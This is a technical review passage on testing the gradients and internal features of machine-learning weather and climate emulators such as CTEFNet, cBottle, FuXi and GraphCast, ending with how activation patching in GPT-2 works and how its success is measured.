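A gradient describes very small changes, so Chen and colleagues also tried changes of realistic size. For each event and input month, they changed sea temperature and wind stress together, following the observed anomalies, in the eastern tropical Pacific, the North Tropical Atlantic or the tropical Indian Ocean. In all three regions the gradient closely predicted how the forecast would change. The check compares the two sides of

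$$\hat f(x+\delta)-\hat f(x)\approx \nabla\hat f(x)\cdot\delta,$$

where $\hat f$ is the network, $x$ its input and $\delta$ the change.

A network's gradient can be checked against the change in its output when an input is changed by a finite amount. This catches programming errors and gradients that hold only over tiny distances. The network $\hat f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(100x)$ would fail the check, because its slope at $x=0$ is 2 but raising $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by only 0.995.

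However, the formula does not include the real ocean. The two-variable model with weights of 0.5 passes exactly, although it responds to $x_1$ only half as strongly as it should. All four convection networks also passed, including the three with poor gradients.

cBottle, the emulator that had memorised stratospheric winds, may be a more realistic example. It is a flow model, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a weather map. The map $X_t$ follows $dX_t = u_\theta(X_t,t,c)\,dt$ from pure noise at $t=T$ to the finished map at $t=0$, where $u_\theta$ is the network and $c$ is the sea surface temperature. Since $c$ influences every step, its effect on a quantity $q$ in the finished map adds up along the way:

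$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial c}=\int_T^0 a_t\,\frac{\partial u_\theta}{\partial c}\,dt.$$

Here $a_t$ is the sensitivity of $q$ to the unfinished map. Ordinary backpropagation through so many steps is impractical. *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models* (Dobra, Pidstrigach and colleagues, 2025) instead computes $a_t$ by solving a second equation alongside the first.

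cBottle's gradients predicted its own outputs well. For yearly changes in the Earth's net radiation, the typical mismatch was 0.07 watts per square metre, compared with 0.23 in an earlier project that estimated the same sensitivities by warming patches of sea in physics-based models. But in the Pacific, cBottle's sensitivities were 10 to 100 times larger than that project's.

The patches were much larger than cBottle's grid cells, so some of the difference may come from smoothing. Dobra and colleagues also suspect that cBottle depends strongly on the date, another of its inputs. Sea temperature follows the seasons, so the training data may not determine how much of a seasonal change the network should attribute to sea temperature and how much to the date. In the two-variable model, weights of 10 and −9 fit the data as well as any other pair that adds up to 1.

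### Agreement with known precursors

CTEFNet's average map resembles the accepted account of how El Niño develops. About nine months before the peak, warmer water in the eastern Pacific and stronger westerly winds over the tropical Pacific raise the predicted index. This fits the Bjerknes feedback, in which warm water in the east weakens the trade winds, letting more warm water move east. Cooler water in the North Tropical Atlantic also raises the predicted index, which agrees with earlier research on that region.

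This check uses knowledge from outside the network, so it could catch a sensitivity with the wrong sign or in an implausible place. But it is fairly easy to pass, because researchers have linked El Niño to so many regions that most patterns would match some published explanation. Writing down the expected regions and signs before computing the maps would make the check stricter. The accepted precursors also come partly from correlations, which a network could learn without learning the causes. Finally, the comparison doesn't test size, so a gradient three times too strong would still pass.

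Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is "consistency with established dynamics rather than direct validation". Because CTEFNet learned from climate models, researchers could test it more directly by making the same changes in one of those models and comparing the responses.

*Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* reports similar evidence for ECMWF's observation-trained network. It examines a forecast of surface pressure in Ireland on 8 November 2022, when the storm that had been Hurricane Martin arrived. One day ahead, the forecast depended most on satellite humidity measurements just west of Ireland, where the storm was. Two and three days ahead, the sensitive area was further west, around the low-pressure systems present at the time.

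### Whether an observation improves the forecast

The GraphDOP researchers also used a diagnostic that adds something the El Niño study lacks, a comparison with what actually happened. Forecast centres use it to estimate how much each observation reduces the forecast error. Let $x_b$ be the observations that the previous forecast predicted, $x_a$ the ones that instruments actually made, and $e$ the squared error of the next forecast. Then

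$$e(x_a)-e(x_b)\approx (x_a-x_b)\cdot\tfrac12\left[\nabla e(x_a)+\nabla e(x_b)\right].$$

Each observation contributes one term to this product, and a negative term means the observation reduced the error. Averaged over January and February 2023, most types of observation improved the 12-hour forecast, but two channels of a microwave satellite instrument made it worse. Both channels mix signals from the surface and the atmosphere, which may be hard for GraphDOP to separate. A map of sensitivities alone would not show this, because the network can be sensitive to a measurement that makes its forecast worse.

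The estimate can also make an accurate observation look harmful. GraphDOP is a few tenths of a degree too cold over northern Canada, so an observation colder than the forecast tends to push GraphDOP further in the wrong direction. The estimate relies on GraphDOP's gradients as well. Withholding the two channels and rerunning the forecasts would check the estimate directly.

### Running the same change in a physical model

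Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, used the emulator FuXi to search for the initial change that most affects a five-day cyclone forecast:

$$\max_{\lVert x_0\rVert\le\delta}\ \lVert M_t(X_0+x_0)-M_t(X_0)\rVert.$$

$X_0$ is the initial state, $x_0$ the change and $M_t$ the forecast. The quantity to maximise is the energy of the differences in wind, temperature and pressure in a 10-degree box around the cyclone's predicted position. The limit $\delta$ keeps the change about as large as the ordinary uncertainty in the initial state. The search starts from a random change, uses FuXi's gradient to improve it, brings it back within the limit if necessary, and repeats this 200 times. (Qin and colleagues searched for current errors in the same way.)

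The researchers did this for 12 cyclones in the western North Pacific, none of them in FuXi's training data, and added each change to the initial state of WRF, a physics-based model. Both models predicted the track of Typhoon Chanthu to within 100 kilometres from the unchanged initial state, but the change put the typhoon more than 1,400 kilometres off that track by day 5 in both. Across the 12 cyclones, the changes affected WRF's forecasts more than random noise of the same size did, or changes made from the errors of earlier FuXi forecasts.

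WRF calculates the weather from physical equations, so FuXi's peculiarities can hardly explain a shift of this size. But the random noise is a weak control, because it varies independently from one grid point to the next and models tend to damp such noise. The errors of earlier forecasts are a better control, and moving the same pattern to another part of the map, as Baño-Medina and colleagues did for Xynthia, would be better still. Pu and colleagues also conclude that their changes are optimal in WRF, but outperforming a few alternatives doesn't show that no other change would produce a larger response.

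Transfer can expose a sensitivity that FuXi has and the atmosphere lacks, but not one that FuXi is missing, because the search finds only changes to which FuXi responds. Finding missing sensitivities would require searching in the physical model and running the result in FuXi. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) describes a method that could help. It estimates fast-growing perturbations from repeated forward runs, so it needs no adjoint and works for both kinds of model, though the experiments use Pangu-Weather. Pu and colleagues changed only wind and temperature, because emulators still handle moisture poorly, so their success doesn't resolve the doubts about humidity raised by SFNO's and GraphCast's gradients.

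Perturbations of this kind can also be judged by how well they work in real forecasts. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *A Synergistic Approach*, built FuXi ensembles from them and made 91 forecasts of cyclone tracks. The average track error was up to 32% lower than that of ECMWF's ensemble. This is weak evidence about the perturbations, since FuXi often predicts tracks better than ECMWF's model even without them. In Pu and colleagues' 12 cases, FuXi's unperturbed forecasts had an average five-day error of 272 kilometres, against 382 for ECMWF's model. A FuXi ensemble with random perturbations would be a fairer comparison.

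The best-matched transfer test uses the simulator that supplied the training data. Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026), in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, trained three networks on 10,000 years of output from the Zebiak–Cane model, a simplified simulation of the tropical Pacific. Each network explained over 95% of the variance in an El Niño index ten months ahead. To find what the networks relied on, the researchers combined the gradients $g_j$ from all $n$ training examples into one matrix and used it to weight the current anomaly $x-\mu$:

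$$M=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n g_j g_j^T,\qquad e=\frac{M^{1/2}(x-\mu)}{\lVert M^{1/2}(x-\mu)\rVert}.$$

The direction $e$ emphasises the parts of the anomaly that the network is usually sensitive to. It was smooth for a convolutional network but had blocky artefacts for a vision transformer, although both networks forecast well.

Hui and colleagues then pushed the Zebiak–Cane model itself along the convolutional network's directions. This generally produced a strong El Niño or La Niña ten months later, and pushing the opposite way could prevent one. At least part of what the network learned therefore holds in the simulator, but it is less clear which part. Ocean currents made up about 55% of the El Niño direction (by squared size), yet they only weakly resembled the currents that usually precede strong events in the simulator. Pushing the currents alone would show whether they matter, and testing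 the transformer's direction in the same way would show whether its artefacts are harmless.

### Optimised initial states in a second network

The initial states that Vonich and Hakim optimised with GraphCast's gradients provide another transfer test. In an earlier study of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, such states improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts about as much as GraphCast's, and the researchers concluded that model error was not critical. But in the larger set of forecasts for 2020, Pangu-Weather's gain at day 4 was only about a third of GraphCast's, and some of its forecasts got worse. This shows that transfer in a single case can be unrepresentative.

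A failure to transfer has several possible causes. The optimised states may compensate for GraphCast's own errors, or Pangu-Weather's errors may cancel a real improvement. Some of the correction is also lost when the state is transferred, because Pangu-Weather takes one snapshot instead of two, has no input for vertical wind and uses a finer grid. Researchers could measure this loss by removing the same information from the optimised state and running GraphCast on what remains.

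Part of the correction may well fix a real error in ERA5. On average, the correction strengthens the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak. But adding the average correction to every initial state reduced the error by only 1% to 2%, so the average correction explains little of the gain.

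In their November 2026 study, Vonich and Hakim also varied how they divided the correction between the initial state and GraphCast itself. The error fell by 74% to 80% with every split, so the fit doesn't show whether the initial state or the model was wrong. When they accepted only changes to the initial state that also helped Pangu-Weather, the two models' gains became much closer, but mostly because GraphCast's shrank.

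Pangu-Weather also stops being an independent test once it helps select the changes. Both networks learned from ERA5, so they may share errors, and input changes designed to cause errors in one network sometimes cause them in others. Vonich and Hakim think this is unlikely here, because their states have to improve a long series of forecasts and the average correction makes physical sense. They suggest trying the states in a physics-based model. Better forecasts there would be much stronger evidence than agreement between two networks trained on the same data.

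## Changing internal features of a weather model

Almost all the experiments so far changed a weather model's input. Researchers can also change an activation partway through the network, as they often do with language models, and check the resulting forecast against the laws of physics. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) does this with an internal feature of GraphCast that responds to tropical cyclones.

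### Splitting layer 8 into features

GraphCast does its central computation on a mesh of 40,962 points covering the globe, with 512 numbers at each point in every layer. These numbers are hard to interpret one at a time, because a single number may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites them as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. If $v$ is the activation at one mesh point, the autoencoder approximates it as

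$$v \approx \hat v = W\alpha + b,$$

where at most $k$ entries of $\alpha$ differ from zero. Each column $w_j$ of $W$ is the direction of one feature, $\alpha_j$ is the strength of that feature at this point, and $b$ is a constant offset. MacMillan and Ouellette mainly used a dictionary of 4,096 features with $k=32$.

To get training data, they ran GraphCast for a single step from each six-hourly ERA5 snapshot over 40 years and recorded 2.39 billion vectors from layer 8, the middle of its 16 layers. The autoencoder multiplies each vector $v$ by a matrix to get 4,096 scores, keeps the 32 largest, sets the rest to zero and rebuilds the vector as $\hat v$ from those 32. Training reduces the difference between $v$ and $\hat v$, with an extra term that reactivates unused features. Training the autoencoder doesn't change GraphCast or use labels for weather events.

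### A feature that detects cyclones

MacMillan and Ouellette then looked for a cyclone feature, using maps on which volunteers had marked cyclones. For each feature, they fitted a small classifier that predicts from that feature alone whether a mesh point lies in a cyclone. They scored each classifier by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged points that are in a cyclone) and recall (the share of cyclone points that are flagged). The best feature scored 0.48, and on maps it closely follows Hurricane Ida and Typhoon Hagibis. The best classifier using one of the 512 original numbers scored 0.01.

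They call the second result essentially random, which is too harsh. There were about 10,000 ordinary points for every cyclone point, so a classifier that flagged every point would score only 0.0002. One that found every cyclone point but also flagged 1% of the others would score 0.02. The feature is still a far better detector, but part of its advantage may come from being exactly zero at most points, which reduces false alarms. A classifier using all 512 numbers would be a stronger baseline.

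As a control, they trained another autoencoder on an untrained GraphCast with random parameters. Its features also had daily and seasonal cycles, so those cycles can come from the input data alone. But its most active features mainly marked fixed regions of the globe, while the trained network's features looked much more like weather. This comparison is by eye. A cyclone score for the untrained network would be more informative, because a hurricane is an extreme input and might stand out even in a network with random parameters.

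### Scaling the feature during Hurricane Ida

A good detector might have no effect on the forecast, so MacMillan and Ouellette changed the feature and ran the rest of the network. They multiplied its strength $\alpha_f$ by $1+\gamma$, rebuilt the activation and added back the part of the original that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct:

$$v_{\text{new}} = \underbrace{W\tilde\alpha + b}_{\text{edited reconstruction}} + \underbrace{(v-\hat v)}_{\text{reconstruction error}}.$$

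Here $\tilde\alpha$ is $\alpha$ with the one entry changed. Since $W\tilde\alpha + b = \hat v + \gamma\alpha_f w_f$, the reconstruction cancels and leaves

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \gamma\,\alpha_f\,w_f.$$

Including the error term ensures that the edit changes the activation only along the feature's direction. Without it, the later layers would receive an imperfect copy of the activation, and the forecast would change even at $\gamma=0$. The edit leaves the activation unchanged wherever the feature is inactive, so it can strengthen or weaken an existing storm but can't directly create one in calm air.

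They started GraphCast at 12:00 on 28 August 2021, as Ida began to intensify rapidly, and ran it for ten days, repeating the edit at each of the 40 steps. They tried changes of 5%, 10% and 50% in both directions. Larger values of $\gamma$ gave stronger winds and lower central pressure, and smaller ones gave a weaker storm. The storm kept roughly the same path and decayed after landfall, except in the run with a 50% increase, where it grew unphysically without limit. Other cyclones they tested responded similarly.

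The runaway growth is probably caused by feedback. A stronger storm in one forecast step becomes part of the next input and activates the feature more, which makes the next push larger. The monotonic response at smaller values is good evidence that the forecast depends on this direction in layer 8. It is weaker evidence that the effect is specific to this direction, because the experiment did not include an equally large push in another direction as a control.

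### Three physical checks

MacMillan and Ouellette next asked whether the edited storms obeyed three physical relationships. The first is hydrostatic balance, in which pressure falls with height just fast enough to support the weight of the air:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z} = -\rho g.$$

Here $p$ is pressure, $z$ is height, $\rho$ is density and $g$ is gravitational acceleration. The forecast temperature of a layer of air therefore has to match the height difference between the pressure levels that bound it. ERA5 doesn't satisfy this perfectly either, and can be off by about 0.1 K at 500 hPa.

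Mass continuity requires that air flowing together horizontally leaves vertically:

$$\nabla_h\cdot \mathbf{v}_h + \frac{\partial\omega}{\partial p} = 0,$$

where $\mathbf{v}_h$ is the horizontal wind and $\omega$ is the vertical motion, measured as a rate of change of pressure. Both relationships largely held in the edited forecasts. The researchers measured the violations as averages, though, which could hide a larger violation near the storm's centre.

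Gradient wind balance is more specific to cyclones. Around the eye, the inward pressure force has to balance the centrifugal and Coriolis forces on the circling air:

$$g\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v_\theta^2}{r} + f v_\theta.$$

$Z$ is the height of a pressure surface, $r$ the distance from the eye, $v_\theta$ the speed of the circling wind and $f$ the strength of the Coriolis effect. At 50 kilometres from Ida's eye, a wind of 40 metres per second requires the pressure surface to rise by about 3.5 metres per kilometre. A wind 10% faster requires a slope about 20% steeper, because the centrifugal force depends on the square of the speed. A network that enlarged every part of the storm by the same percentage would therefore violate the equation. MacMillan and Ouellette calculated the wind from the slope and compared it with the wind that GraphCast predicted. For moderate edits, the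 two agreed closely.

Physics therefore provides a reference for the form of the response, which few edits to a language model have. It doesn't provide one for the size, because the cyclone feature (number 3243 in the dictionary) has no physical unit, and nobody knows how much Ida should strengthen when it rises by 10%. Checking the storm's balance doesn't show whether the size is right either, since a perfectly balanced storm can be much too strong.

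### Whether later layers repair the edit

MacMillan and Ouellette raise a doubt about their own checks. After the edit, the activation passes through eight more layers and a decoder, which turns the mesh activations back into weather maps. If those layers turn almost any input into a plausible atmosphere, the balance between wind and pressure comes from them, and the feature might encode only low pressure. Language models can compensate for internal damage in a comparable way. The forecast loop could also help restore balance. When Hakim and Masanam gave Pangu-Weather a low without winds, the emulator brought the wind nearly into balance within six hours.

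Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, give some reason to take the doubt seriously. They turned the activations after each layer of GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather into weather maps. For each layer, they trained a linear transformation that converts its activations to the form the decoder normally receives, then ran the decoder. They only read the activations and did not edit any forecast.

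In all three models, the early layers made large, smooth corrections and the later ones added finer detail. GraphCast's first layers changed the 500 hPa height by up to about 30 metres and its last ones by about 4. At scales above roughly 1,000 kilometres, the decoded winds were already close to balance with the pressure field at the start of the network. At smaller scales, two measures of imbalance fell by about 30% through the network. A hurricane's core is well below 1,000 kilometres across, so later layers seem to improve balance at that scale. But Beylich and colleagues measured the simpler balance that leaves out the centrifugal force, and they measured it over the globe, so their result doesn't show what happens to an edited storm.

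Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026), in *The physics of AI weather models*, propose a more general account. Each layer adds an increment to the activations, much as a simulation adds a small change at each time step. They picture the activation at each mesh point as the position of a particle in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and they hypothesise that the layers move the particles downhill on a learned quantity like free energy. In simplified form,

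$$\frac{dX}{ds} = -\nabla F(X),$$

where $X$ is the set of positions, $s$ is depth in the network and $F$ is the learned quantity. If this is right, some repair is to be expected. An edit that pushes the particles up the side of a valley would partly disappear as later layers moved them back down, while one that reached another valley would persist.

The evidence for this account is correlational and fairly indirect. Craig and colleagues found that different emulators represent the atmosphere in similar ways, and that GraphCast and Aurora work from large scales to small. In preliminary figures from a workshop talk they gave, the similarity between GraphCast and Aurora was about 0.5 in the winter middle latitudes and 0.8 in the tropics, compared with about 0.95 between versions of GraphCast. But any network might deal with large scales first, since they contain most of the variation and therefore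 most of the error. Perturbing an activation at one layer and measuring whether the perturbation shrinks in later layers would test the account much more directly.

GraphCast can't repair every inconsistency. When Diggikar and colleagues inserted true temperatures into its input, its pressure-surface heights mostly got worse, even though all 16 layers ran after the change. This test differs from the cyclone edit because an inconsistency in GraphCast's input can pass straight to the output. Still, it is some evidence that the cyclone edit was not guaranteed to produce a balanced result.

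Researchers could settle much of this by applying the decoding method of Beylich and colleagues to an edited Ida forecast. If wind and pressure had both strengthened in balance immediately after layer 8, the feature would probably encode both, though some of the balance might still come from the decoder. If balance appeared only several layers later, repair by later layers would be the better explanation. As a control, researchers could make edits of equal size in random directions. If those also produced balanced storms, the balance would be very weak evidence about the cyclone feature. Under either explanation, the edit caused the storm to change.

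### Convection, rotation and a feature fixed to the mesh

*Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (Gu and Last, November 2026) used the same autoencoder to edit other features, with more controls. Gu and Last chose one feature that tends to be active where air is rising strongly and another that tends to be active where low-level air is rotating, and labelled them convection and vorticity. They based these labels on correlations with ERA5. In seven rapidly intensifying cyclones, they lowered each feature to its usual level for that place and season without a storm. This reduced the predicted deepening by a median of 2.5 hPa for convection and 3.0 hPa for vorticity. Editing control features that are active about as often worldwide reduced it by less than 0.1 hPa.

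These controls are weak because they were active inside the storm at only about 2% of the level of the convection features, so removing them could have little effect. Random changes of the same size as the real edit are a better control, but Gu and Last ran these only for a group of three convection features and left them out of their main comparison.

GraphCast usually makes such storms too weak, so they also amplified the features to see whether the forecasts improved. When they chose the best amplification for each storm in hindsight, the error in central pressure fell by a median of 51% with the convection feature and 42% with the vorticity feature. The best amount varied greatly between storms. Tripling the convection feature's excess over its normal level cut the error by 75% for Hurricane Michael but made it about five times as large for Typhoon Haiyan.

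The table shows the results of a fairer test, in which Gu and Last chose the amplification for each storm using only the other six. The bias correction, a standard statistical method, adds the average error for the other storms to the predicted pressure.

| Method | Median error in central pressure |
|---|---|
| No change (in the convection runs) | 6.4 hPa |
| Convection feature amplified | 7.4 hPa |
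| Vorticity feature amplified | 2.5 hPa |
| Bias correction | 2.3 hPa |

The same threefold amplification of the vorticity feature improved the forecasts of all seven storms, but this doesn't show that the feature represents rotation. GraphCast had made all seven too weak, so almost any edit that strengthens storms would help. The errors were also measured against ERA5, whose central pressures for these storms are more than 40 hPa too high. In the conference abstract *Guiding the Forecast*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) report a comparison with storm observations instead. They shifted Aurora's internal state to correct its weak cyclone winds, and say that wind errors fell significantly while the tracks remained accurate.

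Gu and Last's most surprising result is that removing a feature with no apparent meaning in weather made GraphCast's forecasts worse. MacMillan and Ouellette had noticed that some features follow the pattern of GraphCast's mesh. Gu and Last rotated the input weather around the globe by five different angles and found six features that stayed at the same mesh points. Setting one of them to zero raised the two-day error in 500 hPa height by 1.5 metres, or 19%, while removing a feature with similar coverage had almost no effect. Many of the other mesh features mattered less.

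A feature can therefore be important to the forecast without corresponding to anything in the atmosphere. It may not even carry information about the weather. If its value hardly changes from day to day, setting it to zero removes a near-constant input that later layers depend on and gives them activations unlike any they received in training. Replacing the feature with its average at each mesh point would test for this. If the error stayed low, the forecast would depend on the feature's average but not on its variations.

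### A heatwave feature in another emulator

In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) edited a different emulator, SONNY, using a modified autoencoder that learns a separate response curve for each feature. One feature was most active over western Europe during the heatwave of June 2019. When Cheon added the feature's direction to the activations, the 24-hour forecast for Europe warmed by up to 1.4 K on average, and by more than 3 K in parts of France and the Iberian Peninsula. The 500 hPa height also changed in a way consistent with the high-pressure system that caused the heatwave.

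The warming was almost exactly proportional to the size of the push. Cheon interprets this as a continuous scale of heatwave intensity inside the network, but the edit was in the last full-width layer, with little computation left before the output. A steady push there would produce a nearly proportional response for many directions, whatever they represent, and the later layers could do little to counteract it. Cheon did not test other directions for comparison. The steering experiments cover only the heatwave feature, although the paper also describes a typhoon feature as confirmed by steering.

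### What cyclone and moisture features track

Other researchers have studied such features without changing them, so their results are correlations. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (October 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues examined how much a cyclone feature depends on the particular autoencoder. They trained five autoencoders at each of GraphCast's 16 layers, starting from different random numbers, and compared the features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019.

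Every layer had features that followed cyclones, but their quality varied between training runs. At layer 8, the best feature's median F1 for position ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. To measure how widely information was spread, Liu and colleagues gave each feature a share $p_i$ of the total score and calculated an effective number of features,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

This measure equals 1 if a single feature has the whole score and 4 if four features share it equally. In one layer-8 autoencoder, it was about 19 for a storm's position, 60 for the pattern of its pressure field and 700 for its intensity. The intensity score is lenient, which may account for much of the last figure. The leading position feature also followed the pressure pattern well.

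MacMillan and Ouellette's feature is therefore probably one of several that carry cyclone information, and another training run of the autoencoder would divide that information differently. The Ida experiment remains valid for the direction they edited, but GraphCast may have no single cyclone variable. Repeating the edit with each of the five layer-8 autoencoders would show how much the storm's response depends on the choice of autoencoder.

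Liu and colleagues also compared each leading feature with the storm's present position and its position six hours later. In layers 1 to 7, the features matched the present position at least as well as the later one, and from layer 8 onwards they matched the later one better. Layer 8 is roughly where the activations shift from representing the current storm to representing the forecast. An edit there could act like a stronger storm in the input or change the prediction directly, and the forecasts might look much the same in both cases.

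The evidence on atmospheric rivers is similar. MacMillan and Ouellette found a feature that tracks the transport of water vapour, which depends on both wind and humidity, rather than moist air alone. One of the 512 original numbers already reached an F1 of 0.30 by itself, so the autoencoder added much less than it did for cyclones. According to Liu and colleagues, *Mechanistic interpretability of atmospheric rivers in GraphCast* (Mathai, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) found features that track the rivers' intensity and persist from layer to layer. A natural next experiment would be to amplify one of these features and check whether wind, humidity and rainfall change together.

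Correlations of this kind are easy to find in a large dictionary of features. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse probes and murky physics*, trained an autoencoder with 22,528 features on Walrus, a general model of fluids and similar systems, and compared the features with enstrophy, a measure of how much a flow rotates. The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85, but about 10% of the features exceeded the threshold for significance, and their spatial patterns could change completely from one time step to the next. The threshold was too easy to pass because it came from shuffling the enstrophy values in time, which destroys their smoothness. Two quantities that both change smoothly during a simulation can correlate strongly by chance.

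## Activation patching in language models and how its success is measured

MacMillan and Ouellette had to decide how strongly to change GraphCast's cyclone feature. Activation patching, a standard intervention in language models, avoids that decision because the experimenter copies an activation of ordinary size from the same model's run on another prompt. The experimenter must still choose the two prompts, the activation, which run to copy from and how to measure success, and any of these choices can change the result.

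### One patch, step by step

GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, usually completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To find the activations behind this answer, researchers pair the clean prompt with a corrupted one that has a different answer. Here they can change the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right completion. Both prompts are ordinary English with the same number of tokens. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure:

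1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved clean value. The later layers then compute from the new value.
4. Compare the output with those of the first two runs.

The comparison usually starts from the logits, the raw scores that the model gives to each token before converting them to probabilities. Let LD be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The share of the clean behaviour that the patch recovers is

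$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. Then $R = (2+1)/(3+1) = 0.75$, so patching one activation reversed three quarters of the shift away from "Mary".

Researchers usually repeat this for every layer and token position and plot the results as a map. Restoring the vector at the changed word before the first layer always gives $R=1$, because it restores the clean prompt. Restoring the vector at the last word after the final layer also always gives $R=1$, because the model computes its answer from that vector alone. The informative results are between these two points, and they show at which layers the information that determines the answer moves from the changed word to the end of the sentence.

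Patching finds only activations that respond to the difference between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can locate activations that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that make the model answer with a country, since these are the same in both runs.

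### Copying in either direction

Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean activation is necessary to keep the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that these tests can give opposite results. In their example, components A and B both equal 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and C determines the answer. If C is A AND B, patching A alone changes the answer in the clean run but does not restore it in the corrupted run. If C is A OR B, patching A alone restores the answer in the corrupted run but does not change it in the clean run.

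| Circuit | Clean A copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted A copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | A = 1, B = 0, so C stays at 0 | A = 0, B = 1, so C falls to 0 |
| C = A OR B | A = 1, B = 0, so C rises to 1 | A = 0, B = 1, so C stays at 1 |

In an AND gate, the output depends on components A and B both being intact, so restoring only one of them doesn't recover it. Corrupting only one has no effect in an OR gate, because the other is enough to produce the output. Patching A and B together reveals their role in both gates, whether the patch restores or corrupts them.

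Transformers contain similar arrangements. An attention head that depends on the output of an earlier head resembles an AND gate. "Backup" heads resemble an OR gate, because they replace part of another head's contribution when an experimenter disables that head. In one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda quote, backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution. A head that contributed 1 to the logit difference would then appear to contribute only 0.3.

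A component can also be sufficient to restore the answer without performing most of the computation. In a made-up circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved value was computed using the head's output.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) tested GPT-2 Small on sentences like the one about John and Mary, for which earlier researchers had identified a circuit of attention heads. Restoring three "name-mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output, recovered 96% of the clean behaviour on average. Restoring all 13 heads in the circuit recovered 97%. The three heads probably recovered nearly as much because they come last in the chain, so their saved outputs already include the results of the other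 heads.

### One patch, four scores

The logit difference is one of several possible measures. The table shows four scores for the same patch, with the simplifying assumption that "Mary" and "John" are the only possible answers.

| Measure | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
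| Divergence from the clean run | 0 | 1.07 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

Probability is a nonlinear function of the logits. With two possible answers, it equals $1/(1+e^{-\mathrm{LD}})$, where LD is the logit difference. A component that adds 2 to the logit difference raises the probability from 50% to 88% if LD starts at 0, but only from 99.3% to 99.9% if it starts at 5. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because each component adds its output to the running vector, and the logit difference depends on that vector almost linearly. The same contribution therefore gets about the same score whatever the initial logit difference.

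The divergence in the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P) = \sum_i P_{\text{clean}}(i)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(i)}{P(i)},$$

where $i$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. It falls to zero only if the patched run reproduces the whole clean distribution. It can therefore detect side effects that a comparison of two names would miss, but it also counts changes that have nothing to do with the task.

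Accuracy is the crudest measure because it registers only whether the logit difference is positive. A patch that moves the difference from −1 to −0.1 counts as a failure, while one that moves it from −0.1 to 0.1 counts as a full success. Heimersheim and Nanda consider such measures more suitable for confirming a complete circuit than for finding its parts.

The logit difference can also be misleading. If a patch damages the model so badly that both names get the same logit, the difference rises from −1 to 0 and $R$ is 0.25, although the patch has restored no information about Mary. To guard against this, *Test, then Route* (2026) counts an answer as changed only if the two possible answers together keep at least 30% of the probability.

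Researchers can also set the threshold for success in advance, as *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) does. The study copies activations from prompts that state a constraint into prompts where the constraint applies but is unstated. A patch succeeds only if it shifts the gap between the right answer and the tempting wrong one by more than 1 logit unit in the prompts with the unstated constraint, and by no more than 1 in matching prompts without the constraint. The second condition excludes patches that push the model towards the right answer regardless of the question.

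Computing several measures takes little extra computation once the model has run, and agreement between them makes a result more credible. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) used three measures on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which had to state its confidence in an answer. By all three, patching one token position recovered nearly all of the effect, patching a second recovered part of it, and patching the position just after the second recovered little.

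### How much the choices mattered in GPT-2

In 2022 other researchers concluded that GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, looks up facts mainly in its middle feed-forward layers, at the last token of the subject ("Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in"). They corrupted the prompt by adding strong random noise to the vectors for the subject, and used probability as their measure. Zhang and Nanda tested how much this conclusion depended on the method. They built 145 pairs of prompts in which another subject, such as the Colosseum, replaced the original one.

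The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise but hardly peaked with replaced subjects. Across settings, the noise method's peak was two to five times higher. The results also depended on the measure used. The table compares the total effect at the subject's last token with the total at its middle tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
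| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

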